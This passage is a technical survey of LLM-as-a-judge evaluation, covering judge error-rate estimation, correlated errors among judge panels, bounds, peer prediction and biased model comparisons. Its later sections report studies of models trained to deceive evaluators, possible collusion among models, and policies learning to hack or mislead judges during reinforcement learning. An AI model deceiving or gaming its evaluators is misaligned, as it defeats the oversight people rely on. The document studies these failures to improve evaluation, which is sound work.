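The estimates are close for the state capitals and for one of the art datasets. They also show that people were wrong more often than right about one class of artwork, which a majority vote would have hidden. Liu and Chen consider the general-knowledge result reasonable too, but the estimated J was 0.34 and the true J was 0.06. An evaluator who relied on that estimate would treat nearly worthless labels as moderately informative.

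Of the 14 estimated error rates, 11 are below the true rate and none is above it. Shared mistakes would cause such underestimates, because the equations count all agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. Some questions mislead many people in the same way, but Liu and Chen didn't test whether this explains the underestimates.

They then used the estimated rates to score the participants' stated confidence. The resulting surrogate Brier scores differed from the true ones by about 0.04 to 0.14 on average, depending on the dataset. In a forecasting contest with over 1,000 participants and more than 100 geopolitical questions, the points on a plot of surrogate scores against true scores lay roughly along the diagonal. Estimated error rates can therefore help compare forecasters even when they are too inaccurate to correct a pass rate.

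### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard way to estimate each judge's own error rates is older. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, estimate each judge's error rates as if those labels were true.
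2. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each output deserves a pass, then return to step 1 with these probabilities as the new labels.

The cycle stops when the numbers settle. The result includes an error rate for every judge and a probability for every output, whereas the matching equations give only averages for the panel. With the three lenient judges, the probabilities would be:

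| Judges that pass the output | Probability that it deserves a pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97.6% |
| 2 | 65.9% |
| 1 | 8.4% |
| 0 | 0.4% |

A single fail from a lenient judge greatly lowers the probability that the work is good, because such a judge rarely fails good work. An ordinary majority vote gives passes and fails equal weight.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that the judges err independently. Labels from three judges are not enough to test this assumption. Three pass-or-fail labels form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The model needs all seven to estimate the true pass rate and two error rates per judge, which leaves none for estimating how the judges' errors depend on each other.

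### What happens when judges share mistakes

Suppose that the three judges are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. If each passes 0.66 of the outputs, the fraction passed by any two, or by all three, is also 0.66. The formulas then give a sum of 1 and a product of 0, so the judges appear to pass every good output and no bad ones. Because both estimated error rates are zero, the corrected pass rate is the same as the raw score, 0.66. The four-way check wouldn't reveal the problem, since a fourth copy would pass the same outputs.

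Partial copying causes a smaller version of the same problem. In the next table, the judges copy one of their number on some of the outputs, chosen at random, and err independently on the rest:

| Share of outputs with copied verdicts | Estimated e1 | Estimated e0 | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

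Copying on a quarter of the outputs is enough to undo most of the correction.

Even when judges don't copy each other, their errors coincide if some mistakes are hard for any judge to find or if the judges share misconceptions.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of real judges coincide. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label was treated as the true one. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

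Kohli calculated the correlation φ (phi) between the errors of each pair of judges. It is 1 if two judges err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. For k judges, the average correlation gives the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

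The next table shows the accuracy of several ways of combining the votes. It includes results on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The last row shows a simulation of judges who have the same error rates but vote independently. The simulation accounts for judges being less accurate on items that people disagree about.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
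|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges, even though the weights came from true labels. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

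Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is somewhat stronger than the table supports. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the gap. The evaluator would need labels to identify that judge, but accuracy weighting needed them too. The results do show that a larger panel isn't necessarily better, since removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

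Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had made independent errors. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. With independent errors, the expected rate was about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated.

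Part of the correlation comes from the items. Kohli sampled equal numbers with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many had no clear answer. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of nine models was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Human labels on these datasets were also correlated, though less than the models' labels. Ten drawn at random from each item's 100 were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

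In September 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* repeated the measurement with 32 newer models from ten companies. The panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Kohli's formula then gives average error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, higher than the older panel's on all three datasets. The newer panel contained several models from most of the companies, which may explain part of the increase.

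The answer also depends on what the panel is for. An evaluator may want to know how opinion divides on each item, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another, instead of the most common label. In the study, the 32 judges estimated that division as accurately as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

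Choosing panel members carefully helped more than adding more. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. On every dataset, they found a replacement that made the panel's errors more varied and its majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes can add less to a panel than a weaker one that makes different mistakes. But the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

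### Modelling the dependence between judges

One response to correlated errors is to include them in the model. A small example shows why this can change a label. Suppose lenient judges A and B always give the same verdict and judge C is independent. A and B pass an output and C fails it. Dawid–Skene's formula, with the correct error rates but the assumption of independence, gives a 66% chance that the output deserves a pass. In fact the evaluator has only one pass and one fail, and the chance is

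(0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.39

so the more likely label is a fail.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, represent judges' verdicts with the Ising model, which was originally used in physics to describe interacting magnets. The model has one parameter for each judge's tendency to pass outputs and another for each pair's tendency to pass them together. If the pairwise tendencies are the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights must account for the dependence between judges. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about the true label. They prove that a method that assumes independence can keep mislabelling a fixed share of outputs however many judges it has, even if every judge is better than chance.

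They fitted the models without true labels, using six judges and between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting labels:

| Method | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same dependence for good and bad | 88% | 77% | 64% |
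| Different dependence for good and bad | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of 7 or 8 points over the weighted vote are much larger than those in Kohli's tests, so a better method can sometimes recover information that majority voting loses. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't directly contradict each other.

More accurate labels don't guarantee accurate estimates of the judges' error rates, however, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report how well their models estimate those rates. The most flexible version has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 under independence, so it needs plenty of data. It assumes that dependence arises between pairs of judges and takes the same form for every item. The researchers suggest first checking whether the judges' errors remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the labels, and testing the final probabilities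 on a small labelled set.

### Bounds that don't require independence

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a particular form of dependence between the judges' errors can report a range instead of a single number. But Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without outside information, any true pass rate from 0 to 1 is consistent with any set of judge labels, so the range is useless. The judges might produce the same pattern of votes on good outputs as on bad ones, and unlabelled data can't rule this out. Assuming that good outputs receive at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't help, because the numbers could still be equal.

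Minimum levels of accuracy do narrow the range. If the judge passes at least a share a of good outputs and fails at least a share b of bad ones, then

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose a calibration set shows that a judge with a raw score of 0.66 has a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a specificity of at least 0.65. The true pass rate then lies between 0.48 and 0.78. This range is wide, but the judge's exact error rates can change from one test set to the next without invalidating it, as long as they stay within the limits.

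The same reasoning applies to a rule that combines several judges. If three judges unanimously pass 45% of outputs, and a labelled sample shows that at least 90% of those outputs deserve to pass, the true pass rate is at least 40%. The evaluator has to measure the 90%, because calculating it from the judges' separate error rates would again assume that their errors are independent. Kohli's unanimous panel shows how misleading that calculation can be.

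Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also recommend recording which judge gave which verdict. Two passes from reliable judges are stronger evidence than two from unreliable ones, but counting votes treats them the same. In their example, where three models labeled toxic comments, using each model's measured accuracy made the range roughly half as wide as counting votes did.

### Alarms from disagreement

Even without labels, we know that two judges can't both be perfect if they give different verdicts on the same output. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this to weaker requirements, such as a minimum accuracy on each type of answer. The method goes through every possible mix of correct answers and checks whether all the judges could meet the requirement. If no mix allows this, at least one judge falls short.

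The paper illustrates this with 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and two graders, GPT-4 and the benchmark's own authors:

| Grader | Answer A is better | Answer B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Benchmark's authors | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose both graders must be right on at least 70% of each type of pair. The authors chose A four times, so they can meet this requirement only if A is truly better in at most five pairs. By the same reasoning, their three ties allow at most four true ties, and GPT-4's ten choices of B allow at most 14 pairs in which B is better. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there are 25, so there is no answer key under which both graders meet the requirement, and the alarm goes off.

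Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm also goes off when each grader is only required to be right more than half the time. The published counts don't support this. They are compatible with an answer key in which A is better in six pairs, B is better in 14 and five are ties, and with that key both graders could be right on more than half of the pairs of each type. When the check is done correctly, the alarm still never goes off falsely if the answer key is valid.

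It can't identify which judge is wrong, and it doesn't detect cases where the judges agree on a wrong answer. Three identical judges, for example, would never trigger it. It can therefore help find bad panels but can't show that a panel is good.

### Calibrating the whole panel on a few labels

With some human labels, the evaluator can avoid the problem of dependence by treating the panel as a single judge. The evaluator can estimate the error rates of the panel's combined verdict from the calibration set and use them in the Rogan–Gladen correction, or apply PPI++ to the combined verdicts. If three lenient judges erred independently, their majority vote would have e1 = 0.03, e0 = 0.22 and J = 0.76, but if they always gave the same verdict, J would be 0.6, the same as for one of them. The evaluator can tell from the labels which case is closer to the truth, and the correction works in both.

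*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping weaker judges if the aim is to estimate a probability for each output. In theory, an extra judge can't make the best possible forecast worse, because the evaluator can always ignore it. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help, because the evaluator can reverse its verdicts. In practice, though, the evaluator has to learn from a limited number of labels how far to trust each judge.

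*Calibrate, Don't Curate* tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks with known answers. Before calibration, including weaker judges made the results worse. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, all 38 judges together picked the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the best three. The probabilities from Dawid–Skene were badly overconfident on JudgeBench, as one would expect from a method that treats repeated mistakes as independent evidence. Their average logarithmic loss (lower is better) was 1.68, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%.

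After the probabilities were calibrated to fit known answers, the full panel had a lower loss than the five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. The paper recommends at least 30 labels for this calibration.

The size of the reported improvement is hard to explain. The loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the top five. A forecast that favours the wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of the forecasts did so. Yet the panel was wrong on about 26% of the items before calibration, and calibration only rescales its probabilities. Rescaling could remove that many errors only if a different cut-off already separated almost all the right answers from the wrong ones, which is unlikely. Until someone explains these figures, they are weak evidence for keeping every judge or for relying on as few as 30 labels.

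### Peer prediction for language models

Economists have a related problem when they pay people for opinions that nobody can check. Their usual solution, peer prediction, scores each report by how it relates to other people's reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models.

Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, predicts what one of them wrote. The expert makes the prediction twice, before and after it reads a second model's answer. The second model's score is

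log(probability after reading its answer) − log(probability before)

If the expert's probability for the first model's exact answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If it falls to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Each model's final score is its average over pairings with every other model. The method works without the right answer, as long as the expert's probabilities reflect when one answer makes another more likely.

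The idea is that an honest, informative answer reveals more about the facts behind everyone's answers than a misleading or vague one. Qiu and colleagues build on a proof that honesty is an equilibrium (no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest) if all the models share the same background beliefs. They prove that this remains approximately true when beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and experts with a representative range of beliefs.

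They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the loss, with a model of only 135 million parameters as the expert. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

They also compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model to see whether the scores distinguished them. An AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked better as the gap between the expert and the participants grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. In a separate test across 85 subject areas, larger Llama models received higher average scores. The participants were all models from 2024, and the deceptive ones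 were instructed or trained to lie, so the results may not carry over to newer models that mislead evaluators for other reasons.

Qiu and colleagues present peer prediction scores as a way to rank models, for example to check whether a new version is better than the last. The scores don't estimate accuracy, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of a model's answers are right. A model's score would also change with a different expert or different participants. Liu and Chen's method puts scores on a meaningful scale by estimating the error rates first. On five of their seven human datasets, its scores were closer to the true ones than an earlier peer prediction method's scores were. They were about equally close on one and further away on one.

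Both approaches are vulnerable to shared mistakes. If most of the participants hold the same misconception, an answer that repeats it will earn a high score because it helps the expert predict the other answers. The proofs in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* cover a single model that lies while the others are honest, and only one of the four participants in the training experiment was told to deceive. The paper describes collusion, in which several models coordinate their lies, as a problem that needs more work.

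## Comparing models with the same judge

Most evaluations are meant to show which of two models is better. If a judge has the same error rates on both, it shrinks the measured gap between them but on average keeps their order right. If the rates differ, the order can reverse, and some corrections then make the result worse.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose model A gives good answers 50% of the time and model B 55%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of each model's good answers, but it wrongly passes 40% of A's bad answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because A's mistakes are harder to spot.

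| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Correct passes | 0.45 | 0.495 | +0.045 |
| False passes | 0.20 | 0.135 | −0.065 |
| Raw score | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.02 |

When the missed-pass rates are equal, the raw gap has two parts:

p_B − p_A = J_B(θ_B − θ_A) − (1 − θ_A)(e0_A − e0_B)

In this example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.02. The first term is B's real lead, shrunk by the judge's J on B's answers. The second is the advantage A gains from the judge's higher false-pass rate on A's answers. A 6-point difference between the false-pass rates would be enough to cancel B's 5-point lead.

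Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. An error of a few points matters little to a score of 50%, but the gap between two good models is often only a few points, and a larger test set doesn't reduce the error that comes from the judge's bias.

Such reversals happen in practice. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared "oracle" search systems with systems that use a language model to rank results. The oracles placed higher under human judgements, but the AI judges put every system based on a language model above the oracles.

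### Shared and separate calibration

In shared calibration, an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct both models' scores. A new model then needs no new human labels, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is valid if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. In separate calibration, the evaluator measures the rates on each model's own answers, so comparing two models takes twice as many labels.

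With shared calibration, e0 cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = (p_B − p_A) / J

If the evaluator measures the judge on B's answers, J is 0.6 and the corrected gap is −0.02/0.6 = −0.033, which is further from the true gap of +0.05 than the uncorrected gap was. Dividing by a positive measured J doesn't change the gap's sign, so shared calibration can't correct a reversed ranking in that case.

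Fiedler derives the error that the mismatch causes. If A's score is corrected with B's error rates, its bias is

[(1 − θ_A)(e0_A − e0_B) − θ_A(e1_A − e1_B)] / J_B

In the example, the error is 0.05/0.6 = 0.083, so A's corrected score is 0.583 instead of 0.50. If J_B were 0.2, the same mismatch would cause an error of 0.25. Using PPI++ does not remove this error. Fiedler shows that PPI++ stays unbiased with another model's labels only if its weight λ is 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

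Separate calibration gives the right answer on average: (0.65 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.50 for A and (0.63 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.55 for B. The drawback is noise. The table assumes unlimited judge labels and 200 human labels for each model that has a calibration set:

| Method | Human labels | Expected gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0 | −0.020 | 0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared (measured on B) | 200 | −0.033 | 0.003 |
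| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 400 | +0.050 | 0.072 |
| PPI++, separate | 400 | +0.050 | 0.041 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | +0.050 | 0.050 |

Shared calibration gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. The separate methods are unbiased but can't reliably detect a 5-point gap with this many labels. Even with PPI++, an interval of ±5 points would require about 510 labels per model.

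### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons in which model B was truly 5 points better than model A and the judge's two error rates were equal to each other within each model. One set of simulations varied the judge's quality while keeping J 0.05 higher for B than for A. Shared Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate values of J, and less often still as J fell. Separate Rogan–Gladen removed much of the bias, but its estimates were very noisy when the judge was weak. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true gap close to 95% of the time throughout.

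The other set of simulations kept J at 0.3 for model A and raised it for model B. When J was equal for both models, the raw gap between their scores was already much too small, as expected from shrinkage. The bias of shared calibration grew steadily as the difference in J increased. When J was 0.3 higher for B, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. These simulations met all the assumptions of separate calibration, so they show how it performs under the best conditions.

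### The MMLU-Pro study

Fiedler ran a test on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest the test set.

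The shared correction used only Qwen's calibration labels, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets. Here PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and separate Rogan–Gladen used twice as many.

| Estimate | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
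|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Raw gap | −0.127 [−0.173, −0.079] | −0.115 [−0.165, −0.063] | −0.046 [−0.078, −0.016] | −0.038 [−0.070, −0.007] |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 [−0.493, −0.194] | −0.218 [−0.341, −0.117] | −0.089 [−0.156, −0.030] | −0.057 [−0.106, −0.010] |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 [−0.635, 0.528] | −0.066 [−0.641, 0.346] | −0.037 [−0.176, 0.081] | −0.008 [−0.086, 0.072] |
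| PPI++ | +0.149 [0.059, 0.237] | +0.137 [0.042, 0.224] | −0.009 [−0.084, 0.059] | −0.008 [−0.083, 0.060] |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores from both judges put it more than 11 points behind Qwen. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, mainly because it rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The shared correction counted too many of these rejections as wrong answers, so it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when it was 77%.

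PPI++ found the right winner but put the lead at about three times its true size. With Mistral Large as the judge, its interval just missed the true lead. This was probably due more to the random split of the questions than to the poor judge, though Fiedler takes it as a sign that no method is safe with such a judge. In counts that reproduce the published error rates, Gemma 3 leads by 12.6 points on the 239 calibration questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is weak, and those labels alone would therefore have overstated the lead.

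Mathematics looked safer, because the judges' J values were between 0.40 and 0.67 and, for both judges, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero. But although the models were almost equally accurate, the raw scores and the shared correction both gave Qwen a lead that appeared statistically significant. Fiedler calculates that, with Mistral Large as the judge, the mismatch in error rates explains about 5 of the 7 points by which the shared correction underrated Gemma 3.

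A judge's errors sometimes cancel when two models are compared. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, so the raw gap of +0.025 was almost the same as the true gap of +0.026. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would not have known that the judge's scores were too high.

### Checks before trusting a comparison

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval. A low J for either model is a warning, no matter which correction is used. The second check is the difference in J between the models, also with an interval. Shared calibration is indefensible if that interval excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, but it may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero, as it was in mathematics.

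Comparing each error rate separately is a stronger test than comparing J, because J can be the same when both rates differ. A judge with e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.3 on one model and the reverse on the other has the same J for both, but would score two equally good models 20 points apart. In Fiedler's data, comparing the rates separately would have caught two cases that the difference in J missed. In mathematics, Mistral Large wrongly failed 11% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 5% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. On engineering questions, its false-pass rates were 36% and 20%, and the shared correction turned a true gap of 1 point into 21. Neither test would have flagged Gemma 4 31B in mathematics, so passing both does not prove that the rates match.

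These checks need labeled answers from every model, so they lose much of the labeling that shared calibration saves. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a smaller check. The evaluator uses labeled answers from one model to learn what true score each judge score corresponds to, then labels a small sample of answers from each other model and tests whether the average prediction error is zero. In the paper's experiment, calibration on one system carried over to three of four others. It failed for the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful and whose true scores were 0.31 lower than predicted. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment tests the method but not agreement with people. For pass-or-fail labels and a judge like the one in the first example, 100 labels would reliably detect only errors of about 12 points or more.

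Confidence intervals for a gap should come from paired resampling. The evaluator draws test questions at random with replacement, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and separately redraws the calibration questions. The evaluator then recalculates the corrected gap and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Pairing narrows the interval because some questions are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the gap. With raw scores of 0.65 and 0.63, if the judge gave both models the same label on 80% of questions, pairing would make the raw gap's standard error about a third smaller. Pairing can't remove bias, however. Fiedler paired the questions throughout, and the shared intervals still excluded the true value.

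### Ranking many systems

A leaderboard makes many of these comparisons. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by nine systems, and compared the resulting rankings with the users' votes. Of the 36 pairs of systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the users, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each ordered six differently, and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently.

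The judges' errors depended on which company had built the system. The Opus judge scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 higher than voters did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Alibaba's 0.19 lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But judges didn't always favour their own company's systems. Haiku scored Anthropic's systems 0.10 lower than voters did, while Luna scored them 0.25 higher.

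On 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce that preference reliably in 22 pairs. Luna failed to do so in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts.

Requiring a second judge to agree helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on seven of them. When Haiku had to agree, seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other did not help, because both made the same single mistake.

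The reference in this study is one user's vote per pair of answers, which measures taste more than correctness. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result. Other judges agreed much better in *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored the same 1,300 answers. The rank correlations between judges were at least 0.85, with no sign of family bias. Rankings can therefore stay similar when the judge changes, but an evaluator has to test this for their own task and systems.

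### Picking the winner

Choosing the system with the highest score introduces another bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The winner is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this bias for leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. In one case, the top score was about 0.9 points too high, and the adjusted score was 78.3%.

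Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when both true quality and measurement errors follow a normal distribution:

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true scores, e is the spread of the errors, and κ depends on the number of candidates. κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

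Their experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but the formula can also be used to estimate how much a judge adds to the overstatement of the winner's score. Suppose 16 systems would have scores with a spread of 3 points if the judge treated them all alike, and sampling error adds 1.5 points. The winner's score is then 1.2 points too high on average. If the judge also favours some systems over others, with a spread of 3 points, the overstatement rises to 4.4 points. An unlimited test set would reduce it only to 3.8 points, because favouritism doesn't average out as test items are added.

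The winner's curse is worst when a developer reuses a small test set. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. When the same 16 test items were used each time, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. When an AI judge does the scoring, fresh items correct for lucky scores but not for the judge's favouritism, so the selected version also needs fresh human labels.

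A judge can also be much worse at picking the best answer to a prompt than its overall accuracy suggests. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, but choosing its top-rated answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

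Much of that correlation came from GPT-5 recognising which prompts tended to have good answers, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. The 500 easy pairs in that set inflated both figures, and Landesberg found that the benefit didn't always carry over to choosing among four answers.

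### Systems tuned against the judge

A judge's error rates measured before training may not hold afterwards if the developer used the judge's verdicts to train the model. Such training rewards any answer the judge passes, including wrong answers that look right.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the change directly. Small Qwen2.5 models learned to solve school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with a judge's approval as the reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters:

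| Judge | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate late in training | Accuracy on new problems before | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool, but even the 7B judge's false-pass rate nearly tripled. Although accuracy stayed flat under that judge, this isn't evidence against the judge, because training on the correct answers didn't detectably improve this small model either. The judge's errors still changed, and correcting scores with the old error rates would have hidden that. If the lenient judge's false-pass rate e0 rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the true pass rate stays at 0.50, the raw score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives 0.75, an apparent gain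 of 25 points when the true pass rate hasn't changed.

A second judge may not reveal that a model has learned to exploit the first judge's errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against smaller judges and checked them with a stronger reference judge. When the smaller judges didn't reason before scoring, the scores they gave rose while the reference judge's fell, which exposed the problem. Training against judges that did reason raised the reference judge's scores too, but partly because the models had learned to write answers that misled both judges.

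### When the judge itself changes

Companies that offer models online can update or retire them without notice, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out. If the old version of a judge scored model A and the new version scored model B, the gap between their scores reflects both the difference in the models' quality and the change in the judge.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals, then compared which proposals each version placed in the top 30%. The selection changed by 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral-Small, though some of this would happen between two runs of the same version. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the fault.

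The right response depends on how the scores changed. If they all moved by a similar amount, the evaluator can recalibrate them. If their order changed, the evaluator should rescore the old items with the new judge. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, the evaluator shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose telling these cases apart with about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before using the new version to score anything important.

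Detecting a large shift can take far fewer examples. In Sunkavalli's essay study, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays.

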